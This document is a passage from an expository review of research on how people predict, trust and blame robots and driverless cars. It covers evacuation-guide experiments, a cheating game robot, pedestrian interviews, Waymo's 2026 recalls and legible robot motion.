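When one robot led the way, an earlier mistake lowered the share of participants who followed it by 15 percentage points, and a crowd running the other way lowered it by 30. Participants were evidently weighing the robot's advice against other evidence. People at a keyboard face no smoke and have no experimenter nearby, so it is hard to say whether their behavior or that of the people in the conference room better predicts what people would do in a real fire. Wagner reports mixed results from physical experiments meant to confirm the virtual ones.

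In another experiment with a physical robot, Salem and colleagues had the robot make errors and then ask participants to do odd things, such as water a plant with orange juice. Many participants complied, although the errors had made the robot seem less trustworthy to them. They may have thought that little was at stake in an experiment. So a person can obey a robot without expecting it to be right, and researchers who count only how many people follow a robot may overestimate how much people trust it.

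Booth and colleagues tested whether students who didn't know they were in an experiment would let a robot into a locked university residence. Of the people who met it alone, 3 of 16 let it in when it looked like an ordinary robot, and 16 of 21 did so when it seemed to be delivering food. According to Wagner's slides, 13 of the 15 participants who said they had thought it might be carrying a bomb let it in anyway. Whether people thought the robot was acting autonomously didn't predict whether they helped it. This is some evidence against attribution as the cause, although the sample was small. People changed their behaviour because the robot had an apparent purpose, which they could also have recognised in a delivery trolley.

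### A car with a name and a voice

A driving experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of attribution. Waytz, Heafner and Epley, in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), put people in a simulator with an ordinary car, a self-driving car that controlled its own steering and speed, or a comparable self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust*, people in the third group reported more trust in their car, had more relaxed heart rates during a simulated accident, and blamed the car less for it.

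A driver can't learn from a car's name how well it brakes. People with either self-driving car had similar reasons to be ignorant of its abilities, so ignorance can't easily explain the difference. The researchers' explanation is that a machine that seems to have a human-like mind also seems more competent. If so, people misjudged the car's skill rather than its intentions.

Even this experiment leaves other explanations open. The car got its name, gender and voice together, and a pleasant voice might calm a driver without making her think about the car's mind. She might also take the voice as a sign of careful engineering, which would be an inference about design. The result also doesn't show that anyone trusted the car too much. If both self-driving cars drove equally well, they deserved equal trust, so at least one group trusted its car too much or too little. The researchers could have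 found out which only by comparing people's trust with how often the cars made mistakes.

### Refusing a cookie and two dollars

People can also expect too little of a robot, or expect harm. In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) had a man or a small humanoid robot called Nao offer people a cookie, saying it was left over after eating with friends. In half of the cases, the man or robot also offered to pay them two dollars to eat it. The researchers showed the offer as a picture to 466 Americans online and made it in person to 224 people at a New Zealand university. The acceptance rates below are derived from their published statistical model.

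| Who made the offer | Accepted the cookie | Accepted the cookie with $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, on screen | 26% | 12% |
| Robot, on screen | 53% | 40% |
| Man, in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot, in person | 61% | 30% |

Adding money made people less willing to accept the offer in all four cases. Lebrun and colleagues attribute this to "phantom costs", hidden drawbacks that people imagine when someone is too generous for no good reason. Among people who met the robot in person, 7 of 56 mentioned such suspicions when it offered only a cookie, compared with 28 of 60 when it also offered money.

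Refusing was reasonable for anyone who really had such a suspicion. As an invented example, suppose that a student values the cookie at $1 and would count being poisoned as a loss of $500. If she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has tampered with the cookie, she should expect to gain 50 cents by eating it. If the offer of $2 makes her raise that chance to 1 in 100, she should expect to lose $2:

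1 + 2 − (500 × 0.01) = −2

Her choice follows from her belief, so any error must be in the belief.

The two dollars halved the acceptance rate in person without changing what Nao could do, so ignorance of the robot's abilities is a poor explanation. People must have been thinking about why they were getting the offer, but it's unclear whose reasons they had in mind. Someone who refused the robot's money may have suspected the person who had put it on the table. The online participants rated whether "the robot" had hidden reasons, but the researchers didn't ask about its owner. When the robot offered money, the average rating rose from 2.84 to 3.97 on a scale of 1 to 7, which is still just below the neutral midpoint. When the man offered money, it rose from 3.32 to 5.08.

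The paper's title says that people "infer bad intentions", which is a stronger claim about the robot than the ratings support. People who suspected a hidden reason were also right, because a researcher sitting a few metres away was controlling the robot to see what they would do. They were wrong only if they expected the cookie to harm them.

### A robot that cheats

Hart's course slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, describe a 2010 experiment that he ran at Yale with Short and other colleagues. People played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot built to resemble an infant. Nico played fairly with some of them and cheated the others on three rounds. In one version it declared itself the winner of rounds it had lost, and in the other it changed its hand after seeing the player's.

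Players in both cheating groups rated the game as less fair and less honest than players in the fair group did, and Nico's cheating also affected which mental states they attributed to it. Nico had no wish to win, but its programmers had made it cheat, so a player who concluded that it was a cheat and expected more cheating would have predicted its behavior well.

A player who thought that Nico had misread her hand would have predicted it badly, because she would expect its wrong calls to favour her as often as they favoured Nico. Three wrong calls are enough to make her reconsider. If they were honest errors, the chance that all three would favour Nico is 1 in 8. Suppose she began by thinking there was a 5 percent chance that someone had programmed it to cheat. Her probability should now be:

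0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.125) = 0.30

She should therefore expect the next wrong call to favour Nico with a probability of 0.65. These figures are illustrative. Seeing Nico change its hand is stronger evidence, because it is very unlikely to have picked the winning gesture each time unless it had read hers correctly.

Attributing intentions to Nico was useful in this case because it identified a real pattern in the robot's behavior, but it could also mislead players. A player who concluded that Nico was dishonest in general might disbelieve it when it told her the time, even though its makers had programmed it to cheat at only one game.

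### Misread breakdowns

The most instructive study of how people interpret a robot's malfunctions was meant to test whether the way a robot speeds up and slows down affects people's opinion of it. Participants tidied a home-like room with a mobile robot called Fetch, whose navigation software sometimes got stuck. The robot then paused or turned on the spot to free itself, and participants had to make sense of this without an explanation.

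The researchers later sorted the participants' comments into three themes: the robot's sentience, its competence and its physical form. People had interpreted the same manoeuvre differently. Fetch also moves a camera in its head to help it navigate, and an onlooker can easily mistake that movement for a glance. The robot cleaner that turns a full circle in the kitchen doorway might be making the same kind of recovery move.

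In cases like this, anyone who knew the software would recognise the manoeuvre, but people who don't know it describe the robot as if it had a mind. Such a description may still help them predict what it will do. An onlooker who thinks "it's lost and is looking round" will expect the robot to turn for a while and then carry on, and she will probably be right, but one who thinks "it's waiting for me to move" may step aside for no reason. The researchers collected participants' opinions but not their predictions, so nobody knows which of them would have forecast the robot's next move best.

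Robinette, Howard and Wagner found a simpler kind of misreading while choosing failures for their virtual guide. In one trial version, the robot nearly reached the exit and then kept driving into a wall. Participants didn't understand that it was hitting the wall, so they didn't realise it had failed. In another, it searched everywhere in the maze except where the exit was, then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. They may have correctly thought it was looking for the exit, but they overestimated its chance of finding it.

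### Who gets the blame

When a robot does something wrong, people may blame the robot, its makers, its user or the circumstances. In *I Blame You Anyways!*, Horstmann and Krämer tested whether blame depends on who decided what the robot would say, using an online experiment with 394 people. Participants took a quiz, and the humanoid robot Pepper either praised them or insulted them, for example by saying "I am impressed by how bad you are at this." Some had read that Pepper generated its feedback autonomously, and others that programmers had written it in advance. The description also presented Pepper as either a future assistant or a competitor for human jobs.

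The paper sets out the design and hypotheses but reports no results. Horstmann and Krämer expect people to judge a rude Pepper more favourably if they believe that programmers wrote its remarks, because the programmers are then responsible. The design is good for separating attribution from ignorance, because participants who have just read that someone else wrote the insult know where it came from. If they still hold Pepper responsible, they are either treating it as the author of its words or, as Clark and Fischer would say, responding to the character it depicts.

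Earlier findings on autonomy and blame are mixed. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as they blamed environmental factors, but blamed an autonomous one almost as much as its human partner. In another experiment, participants held a partner *more* responsible the less agency it seemed to have, whether it was a person, a computer or a robot. In the car study, people blamed the car less when it had a name and a voice. Perhaps people are slower to find fault with a machine that seems to have a mind, but blame it more once they think it is at fault. No experiment discussed here has tested both effects together.

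Stedtler and Leventi make a philosophical argument that people judge a faulty robot partly by the social group it seems to belong to. In one experiment, male participants preferred an apologetic female voice to an apologetic male one. In another, men said they liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same. Many voice assistants have female voices, and Stedtler and Leventi worry that people who get used to female-sounding machines apologising and putting things right will blame women more when women don't.

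There is some evidence that people carry habits from robots over to other people, but the specific prediction about blame is untested, as Stedtler and Leventi acknowledge in calling for more research. Their examples do introduce stereotypes as a source of error, separate from theories of the robot's mind and mistakes about its abilities. A man who knows exactly how a female-sounding robot works may still expect it to apologize because of a stereotype.

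### Forty-three errors in a hallway

Most of these experiments put people in situations they would never otherwise meet. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) instead left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and let passers-by order from it (*Signal or 'Noise'*). They recorded 39 complete interactions with 49 people, some alone and some in groups of up to seven. They planned some of the robot's mistakes, such as failing to put a cup under the machine or leaving out the coffee capsule, and had the robot correct them. It also made unplanned mistakes, bringing the total to 43.

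People spoke to the robot during 14 percent of the errors, or about six of them, and laughed during 35 percent. They also laughed in 33 percent of the interactions at moments when nothing had gone wrong, so laughter alone is weak evidence that someone has noticed a mistake. Groups reacted in more complicated ways than individuals, and much of what they said had nothing to do with the robot. But some people volunteered useful information about what had gone wrong.

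Few people addressed this robot, perhaps because it had no face and couldn't hold a conversation, although a recorded or synthetic voice warned people who reached into its workspace. The result counts against the idea that people naturally treat a robot's error as the act of a person, but it doesn't show how participants explained the errors to themselves. Someone who says "you forgot the cup!" to a robot arm may be attributing a lapse of memory to it or just joking with her friends, and someone who watches in silence may be wondering what it wants. Participants had also chosen to cross a taped line into an area where they knew cameras would record them, so the sample probably left out people who were in a hurry or disliked robots.

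### When attribution helps

*Robots As Intentional Agents*, a review of research on humanoid robots, argues that people who see a robot as having intentions feel more connected to it, show it more empathy and work better with it on shared tasks. Making every robot look as mechanical as possible could therefore lose these benefits. People know from experience what it is like to be human but not what it is like to be a machine, so they naturally start by using their understanding of people to interpret a robot. The review accepts that this approach produces wrong predictions where a robot behaves differently from a person, and recommends that designers help people switch it on and off as needed.

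Attributing intentions to a robot clearly helps people cooperate with it in some cases. A visitor who thinks a robot cleaner wants to recharge will move a bin out of its way, but so will an owner who knows only what the manual says. Good cooperation may therefore come from ordinary knowledge of the robot, and overtrust from ordinary ignorance, so researchers have to rule these out before crediting or blaming attribution. People can also like a robot more while working less well with it. In one experiment, people who did memory and sequence tasks with a robot felt more positive about it when it made mistakes, but performed worse.

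Too little trust can do as much harm as too much. In Wagner's virtual evacuation, 55 percent of the people who saw a crowd running the other way didn't follow a robot that had made no mistakes. If a robot in a real fire knew of a safe exit, most of these people would be worse off for ignoring it. A more human-like guide might have persuaded some of them, but a name or a voice would presumably make a faulty guide more persuasive too. People would then rely more on both reliable and faulty robots, and be no better at telling which to follow.

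## What driverless cars show about prediction on public roads

A pedestrian who meets a driverless car has a few seconds to decide whether it will stop. She may be hit if she wrongly expects it to stop, but loses only a little time if she wrongly expects it to drive on, so she should be very sure it will stop before she steps out. With ordinary cars, people get some of that assurance from the driver's face and hands.

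### One crossing, with and without a driver

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with no traffic lights, and a car 40 metres away is approaching at 30 miles an hour. It will reach her in about three seconds unless it slows down. If somebody is driving, she can predict what he will do from the car's speed and from his gaze and gestures. If the car slows, he is probably going to stop. If he looks straight at her, he probably knows she is there, and if he waves, he probably means to let her go first.

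When nobody is at the wheel, other road users can't rely on a driver's gaze or gestures. They can still watch the car's speed, its position in the lane, and its indicators, headlights and hazard lights. The sensors on its roof don't help much, because they cover every direction at once and don't turn towards a person when they detect one.

Some self-driving cars carry an operator who sits in the driver's seat without driving, and what the operator does can mislead other road users. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 US residents who regularly met driverless cars. Twelve of them described operators who monitored the car while also taking notes, chatting or using a laptop. A pedestrian who sees an operator looking at his laptop may conclude that the car hasn't detected her, even if it has. But operators do sometimes intervene. One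 participant had caught the eye of operators who then held the car back and waved the participant through.

Eye contact tells a pedestrian that a driver has seen her, which doesn't guarantee that he will stop. One participant ran the two together, saying that with a human driver "you can make eye contact, and you know that the person's gonna stop". Drivers sometimes see a pedestrian perfectly well and go first anyway. The chance that a car stops depends on both questions:

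P(stops) = P(seen) × P(stops if seen) + P(not seen) × P(stops if not seen)

A car that stops for a pedestrian hasn't necessarily detected her, because it might have stopped for another reason, such as a cyclist.

| Approaching car | Chance it or its driver has seen her | Chance it stops if so | Chance it stops if not | Chance it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, no eye contact | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
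| Human driver, eye contact | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Driverless car | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With these figures, she should be more confident that the driverless car will stop than that the driver looking at her will, although she is less sure that the car has detected her. If she thinks the chance of detection is below about 0.85, perhaps because it is dark, she should have more confidence in the driver.

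Slowing is the most useful cue pedestrians still have, because it is evidence that a car will stop, whether a person or a computer is driving. It is weaker evidence that the car has detected a pedestrian. One interviewee took a car's braking as a sign that it had seen them, but a car may brake for a cyclist and move off once the cyclist has gone, even with a pedestrian in front of it.

### People who meet the cars every week

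Nordhoff and colleagues wanted to hear from people with real experience of driverless cars, since most earlier studies had used simulators, staged encounters or imagined ones. They found most participants through a recruitment agency and seven through an online forum about self-driving cars. Of the 34 who said how often they met driverless cars on foot, 26 did so at least once a week. The researchers asked open questions and counted how many people raised each theme.

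| What participants described | Number out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Being more cautious around driverless cars | 19 |
| Letting the car pass before moving | 17 |
| Cutting in front of it, slowing it down or stepping out to make it stop | 10 |
| Making eye contact with human drivers | 31 |
| Making eye contact with automated cars | 9 |
| Responding to how the car moves | 17 |
| Being unsure whether the car had detected them | 20 |
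| Being unsure what the car would do next | 18 |
| Finding the car's behaviour predictable | 10 |
| Finding the car reliable from one encounter to the next | 20 |

These counts cover only what people mentioned in conversation, so they aren't equivalent to survey results. Someone who didn't mention cutting in front of a car may still do it, and one person can appear in several rows.

The cautious participants were often unsure whether a car could detect them. One said, "I can't tell if it can see me or understand my behaviors," and preferred to wait for the car to go. Others had decided that the cars would always stop, and took advantage of this. One drove into gaps in front of them, another waited until the last second and stepped off the kerb, and a cyclist rode more and more slowly to see what a car behind would do, until the car stopped completely.

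Stepping off a kerb in front of a car is better evidence of what someone expects than an answer on a questionnaire, because the person risks injury if they are wrong. But it doesn't show how they made the prediction. The participant who merged in front of the cars expected them to stop "because they see you", which attributes a perceptual belief to the cars. Another was confident because a car "always slows down the same way", which requires only remembering how cars have behaved before.

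Some of the nine who sought eye contact did so even when nobody was in the driver's seat. This may have been habit rather than a sign that they thought the car had a mind. One of them said that looking for a human face was "probably the way I'm programmed". Someone who has checked drivers' eyes at every crossing since childhood will probably keep doing it for a while, whatever she thinks about robots.

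Twenty people described the cars as reliable, while 18 were unsure what they would do next. These views are compatible, because someone can be certain that a car won't hit her without knowing where it will stop. Participants complained of cars that slowed in places where no human driver would, or stopped much closer to a cyclist than drivers usually do, and 27 had seen or heard of cars getting stuck. Participants were good at predicting whether a car would hit them, which matters most to a pedestrian, but poor at predicting where it would slow or stop, which matters to a driver behind it.

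The interviews don't show how often people's predictions came true, because nobody recorded the predictions. They also describe cars running older software, since the journal received the paper in April 2024 and the companies have changed their software many times since.

### Slopes, weather and repeated crossings

A pedestrian can also judge a car without considering who or what is driving it. Coventry University (2025) reports a study with Deakin University in which 281 people decided whether to cross in front of automated vehicles. They were more likely to cross in sunny weather, when the vehicle was travelling uphill, and when it was small and far away. William Payre, one of the researchers, attributed people's caution on steep roads to "their own experience" rather than to the automated vehicle.

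These people were taking the physical stance described earlier, and with good reason. At 30 miles an hour on a level road, a car that brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop. With the same braking force, it would need about 20 metres going up a 10 percent slope and about 36 metres going down one. A driverless car might brake harder downhill to compensate, but a pedestrian doesn't have to know whether it will to be fairly confident that a car climbing towards her *could* stop. She can't tell from the slope whether the car has detected her.

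The researchers also sorted participants into risk-averse, resolute and indecisive pedestrians, using traits such as agreeableness and a tendency to make errors. Two people who predict the same behaviour from the car may therefore act differently, one crossing at a 90 percent chance that it will stop and the other waiting for 99 percent. This means that the moment a pedestrian steps out is not enough on its own to infer what she predicted.

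In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues tested whether people's trust in driverless cars changes when they repeatedly meet real ones. Thirty-three people spent 20 minutes crossing a public road as many times as they safely could, at a zebra crossing with no traffic light. Commercial robotaxis used the road, and Pony AI supplied another that drove back and forth. A safety driver sat in the front of that car but never intervened. Participants had to judge for themselves what each approaching vehicle intended.

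Participants trusted automated vehicles more after the crossings. Trust rose more among people who said they would feel safe interacting with such vehicles, but they were asked about safety only after the crossings, so their good experience may have influenced both their trust and their sense of safety. People who reported making more mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without looking, also trusted the cars more. Chang and colleagues suggest that these people had more reason to trust the cars than cautious pedestrians did, because the cars had responded safely to their errors.

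That explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured trust, not prediction. The researchers didn't ask participants before each crossing whether the car would yield, so we can't tell whether participants got better at predicting this or just felt more comfortable. Trust can rise without new evidence of how well a car brakes, as it did in the driving simulator when a car had a name and a voice. In this experiment, participants did have new evidence, but it was all favourable because the cars put safety first throughout. Chang and colleagues accept that further research should examine what happens after a failure or near-crash.

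### Displays on the outside of the car

If pedestrians miss seeing a driver's face and hands, companies could replace them with an external signal, such as a strip of light, a symbol, a written message or a sound. The interviewees liked the idea, though the researchers had asked them about it directly. Thirty-seven supported screens with symbols or text. Sixteen thought displays were unnecessary because the cars already drove carefully, and eight expected to need them only until people learned to trust the technology.

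They wanted different messages. Thirty wanted to know whether the car had detected them, 32 wanted to know what it was about to do, and 36 wanted it to respond to human signals or give instructions such as "Go ahead". A pedestrian could be misled if she mistook one of these messages for another. A car that signals "I have detected you" may still not stop. "I am stopping" applies only to the car that displays it, but a pedestrian who reads "Go ahead" may think the car in the next lane will stop too. The robotaxis in Chang and colleagues' experiment had a roof light that showed only that they were driving themselves. Knowing this helps a pedestrian decide which cues to look for, but she can't tell from the light what the car will do.

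Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether displays on cars change people's behaviour. According to Nordhoff and colleagues' review, Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2020) and Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that pedestrians crossed earlier when a car had a display, because it made them more trusting and more comfortable about crossing. In the 2020 simulator experiment, some people also stepped into the road when the display was wrong and the car didn't yield. But the review lists at least six studies in which displays had no effect on crossing, including Carlowitz and colleagues (2023) and Lau and colleagues (2024).

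Timing may be one reason for the difference. People who watch the car's speed learn nothing new from a display that comes on when the car is already visibly slowing. If the display comes on before the car slows, they get the information earlier but have to take it on trust.

An invented example shows how much trust this might involve. Suppose that cars stop for a waiting pedestrian 80 percent of the time at a certain crossing. The display lights up in 99 percent of the cases in which the car then stops, and by mistake in 5 percent of the cases in which it doesn't. When the display is lit, the chance that the car will stop is:

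(0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.988

That is a large improvement on 80 percent. But a pedestrian who always stepped out as soon as the display lit up would, about once in every 80 times, step in front of a car that wasn't stopping. Waiting another second to see the car slow would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would also use up most of the time the display saved.

Crossing earlier is an improvement only if the car stops; otherwise it is dangerous. Earlier crossing therefore doesn't show that a car's display works well. Researchers have to include faulty displays in their experiments to find out whether people have become better at predicting the car or only more willing to cross.

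### Cones, patrol cars and hand signals

Pedestrians mostly need a car to stop for them, while police officers and road crews need it to understand improvised instructions. Two recalls showed what can happen when it doesn't. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed both on 19 November 2026 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they apparently covered all 4,488 cars in its fleet.

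The first recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the recall notice, which lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three of its cars entered lanes closed for construction and marked with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

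The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were creating a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the officers blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a rolling roadblock, a patrol car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example so that others can clear debris further on. Hogan, a motoring journalist, was confused the first time he met one, but he slowed down and stayed behind, since an officer who drives like that probably doesn't want to be overtaken.

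No traffic rule required the driver to do that. He worked out what the officer wanted, and the officer could hold back several lanes of traffic with one car because nearly all drivers do the same. The officer's prediction therefore relied on drivers' ability to work out the officer's intentions. The prediction failed for the Waymo car, whose software handled the situation badly.

California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the company's operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall.

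The second recall concerned intersections where somebody directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, before filing the recall.

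A human driver who has seen an officer raise her hand will normally keep waiting if a lorry passes between them, because he remembers the instruction and assumes it still applies. An officer who has seen a robotaxi obey her signal has good evidence that the car detected it, and she will naturally expect the car to remember it too. As at the crossing, she still has to predict what the car will do after detecting her, but here it has already stopped and she has to predict whether it will stay stopped.

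Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. A parent who saw the car stop would have had good reason to think it was safe for a child to cross.

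### The company's record

Waymo replied that the recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and that its cars make roads safer by reducing crashes caused by human impairment, distraction or error. According to Rivers, the company says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that earlier in 2026, after more than 170 million miles without a human driver, Waymo claimed a 13-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo's claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

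These figures give the pedestrian at the crossing a better basis for expecting the car to stop than anything she could observe in a week. They are much less useful to a road worker, because they average over all the miles the cars have driven, and closed lanes make up only a small part of those miles. The crash figures also leave out the eleven closed-lane incidents, because nobody crashed. A car that enters a lane full of workers and avoids them doesn't add to the crash figures, even though the workers had good reason to think it wouldn't enter.

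### The car's failure and the bystander's prediction

A car's mistakes and a bystander's mistakes about the car can occur separately.

| | The bystander expected it | The bystander didn't expect it |
|---|---|---|
| The car behaved properly | It stops for a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing | It stops in an empty street for something that only its sensors have detected |
| The car failed | It blocks a junction, as a resident has seen such cars do before | It drives into a coned-off lane where a crew is working |

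The recalls show that the cars failed, but they are weaker evidence about what people predicted, because nobody asked the officers and road crews what they had expected. Crews probably expected most drivers to stay on the other side of their cones, since there would otherwise be little point in putting them out. But crews also know that drunk or distracted drivers sometimes ignore cones, so they may never have been completely confident about any vehicle.

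If the workers did expect the cars to keep out, they could have reasonably predicted this in several ways. A worker who took the intentional stance would assume that the car believes whatever its surroundings make plain, including that the lane is closed. One who took the design stance would assume that a company wouldn't put a car on a freeway unless it could recognise cones. One who relied only on habit would have seen thousands of vehicles stay out and would expect the same of this one.

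To do better, they would have needed to know how this particular machine goes wrong. Waymo had given some of that information four months earlier, in a recall over construction zones. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might enter freeway construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

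Those two causes look identical from the roadside but lead to different predictions. If the car hasn't recognised the zone, an observer who knows this can treat the error as a mistaken belief and expect clearer markings to help. If it has recognised the zone but gives more weight to avoiding a vehicle beside it, the observer was wrong about how it chooses, and more cones won't help. A human driver might also swerve into a closed lane to avoid a crash, but would probably brake as soon as he saw the workers, whereas the filing describes cars that could drive through at speed.

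So the bystander's error was understandable and didn't necessarily come from treating the car as a person. People use cones and hand signals on the assumption that whoever is driving will interpret them in the usual way. A worker could know that no one was in the car and still have no better assumption to use.

### Does experience improve prediction?

Experience probably improves predictions about ordinary encounters. Familiarity came up in 24 of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviews, and one participant had found the cars unsettling at first but was getting used to them. After very few demonstrations, people also corrected a wrong assumption about what the robot Pepper could see. Driverless cars may even be easier to learn about than human drivers, because thousands of robotaxis run much the same software. Someone who watches one human driver stop learns little about the next driver, but someone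 who has learned how one robotaxi approaches a crossing has learned something about all of them.

How much pedestrians learn about driverless cars depends on how they cross. A pedestrian who always lets the car go first rarely finds out whether it would have stopped for her, so she can remain doubtful for years without being proved right or wrong. The participant who bluffed the cars found out every time. This could explain why the most confident people in Chang and colleagues' experiment included those who admitted to careless crossing.

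A run of good experiences also supports less confidence than it seems to. Suppose a pedestrian has stepped out 30 times and the car has stopped every time. If that is all she knows, the car could still fail to stop almost 1 time in 10, because a car that failed that often would have about a 5 percent chance of stopping 30 times in a row. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100 with the same confidence, she would need about 300 stops in a row. At two crossings a day, that would take five months, and she would have learned very little about how the car behaves in snow or when an officer is directing traffic.

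One bad experience doesn't necessarily make people distrust driverless cars either. One participant in the interviews described jogging across a side street about a month earlier when a turning car failed to slow down. Nordhoff and colleagues count this as a case of an automated car nearly hitting someone. The same participant said that crossing in front of these cars was no longer a concern, because they had stopped so many times before. That confidence may be well calibrated, since one failure among hundreds of encounters is a low rate, but even a few failures of that kind could seriously injure a pedestrian.

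Software updates make past experience even less useful. A human driver's habits change slowly, but a company can reprogram its whole fleet overnight, and people on the street can't see that anything has changed. They also can't safely assume that an update has worked. Three cars entered coned-off lanes three days after Waymo's update of 6 November. NHTSA is also investigating nearly 3,000 Waymo cars for passing stopped school buses, and Claims Journal reports that most of those violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

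## Whether robots can be made easier to predict

Pedestrians and road workers have little chance to study how each new robot behaves, so some researchers try to make the robots easier to predict. They can change how a robot moves, have it explain what it is doing, or give it a face and a voice to encourage people to treat it as an agent. Any of these changes may make people feel that they understand the robot, whether or not they get better at predicting what it will do.

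### Reaching for one of two cups

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a robot's movement. Predictable motion is what an observer expects when she already knows the robot's goal. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently, for example which of two cups a robot arm is about to pick up.

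The two properties depend on inferences in opposite directions, as the notation in Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, makes clear. If g* is the robot's real goal, then:

- the most predictable path is the one that maximises P(path | g*)
- the most legible path is the one that maximises P(g* | path so far)

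Bayes' rule connects them, as it connected a robot cleaner's turn with its goal. Here the robot's designer uses the rule to find a movement that will lead an observer to infer the robot's goal correctly.

The designer also has to make an assumption about what observers expect. Dragan and colleagues assume that observers expect efficient movement, so they consider a path less likely the less efficient it is. In the simplest version, efficiency depends only on distance, and P(path | goal) is proportional to exp(−extra distance / λ), where the extra distance is how much longer the path is than a direct reach to that goal. A larger λ means that the observer is less surprised by detours.

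Suppose the hand starts 60 cm back from the midpoint between the cups, which are 20 cm apart. The robot wants the right-hand cup, λ is 2 cm, and the observer starts by thinking that each cup is equally likely. The table compares three paths. In each, the hand moves in a straight line to a point 20 cm forward, and from there in a straight line to the cup. (The figures are illustrative.)

| Path | Distance to the right after 20 cm forward | Extra distance over the whole reach | Observer's probability for the right cup at that point | Likelihood relative to the straight path, if she knows the goal |
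|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3 cm | 0 cm | 0.69 | 1 |
| Slightly bent | 10 cm | 1.5 cm | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Strongly bent | 20 cm | 8.7 cm | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The straight path is the most predictable, but a third of the way along it the observer still can't be sure which cup the robot is heading for. She can tell much sooner from the slightly bent path, which is 1.5 cm longer. However, an observer who already knew the goal would find the bent path less than half as likely as the straight one, and might wonder what the robot was avoiding.

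This conflict disappears if the cups are far apart, because a robot reaching for one cup is then very unlikely to move straight towards the other. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that the two properties can conflict. According to Goyal and colleagues, participants in these experiments watched only the first part of a recorded reach, predicted the robot's goal and said how confident they were. Motion counted as more legible if participants made correct, confident predictions earlier.

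Bending the path as much as possible would be a mistake, although the figures in the table support it, because a real observer can think of goals that the designer left out. Suppose there is also a plate 35 cm forward and 35 cm to the right of the hand's starting point, and the observer thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the robot wants it. After she sees the start of the slightly bent path, her probability for the right cup is still 0.89. After the start of the strongly bent path, which leads straight towards the plate, it is only 0.24, and her probability for the plate is 0.76.

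Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, dealt with this problem by limiting how far the motion could depart from what observers expect. In their studies with people new to the robot, exaggerating the motion within this limit made it significantly more legible. Exaggerating it further made it confusing and significantly reduced people's confidence about the robot's goal.

### When the robot is guessing what a person wants

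People with motor impairments can use a joystick to control a robot arm that predicts which object they want and helps them reach it. Engineers call this shared autonomy. If two objects lie in almost the same direction and the arm moves efficiently, the user can't tell which one it is helping her reach. She may keep steering when she could let go, or notice a wrong prediction too late. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *Legible Shared Autonomy* by having the robot exaggerate its movement towards the object it predicts the user wants.

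In the first test of the method, 20 people steered a dot on a screen towards one of two closely spaced objects. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and participants were asked which object the robot had inferred they were aiming for.

| Exaggeration | Named the robot's inferred goal correctly | Average rating for intuitiveness (1–10) | Average rating for collaboration (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
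| None | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| Medium | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| High | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

People nearly always identified which of two objects the robot was moving towards when it exaggerated its path, but did little better than chance when it didn't. Few studies of robots have measured such a large improvement in people's ability to infer a robot's goal, although the setup favoured exaggerated motion because the efficient paths to the two objects were almost identical.

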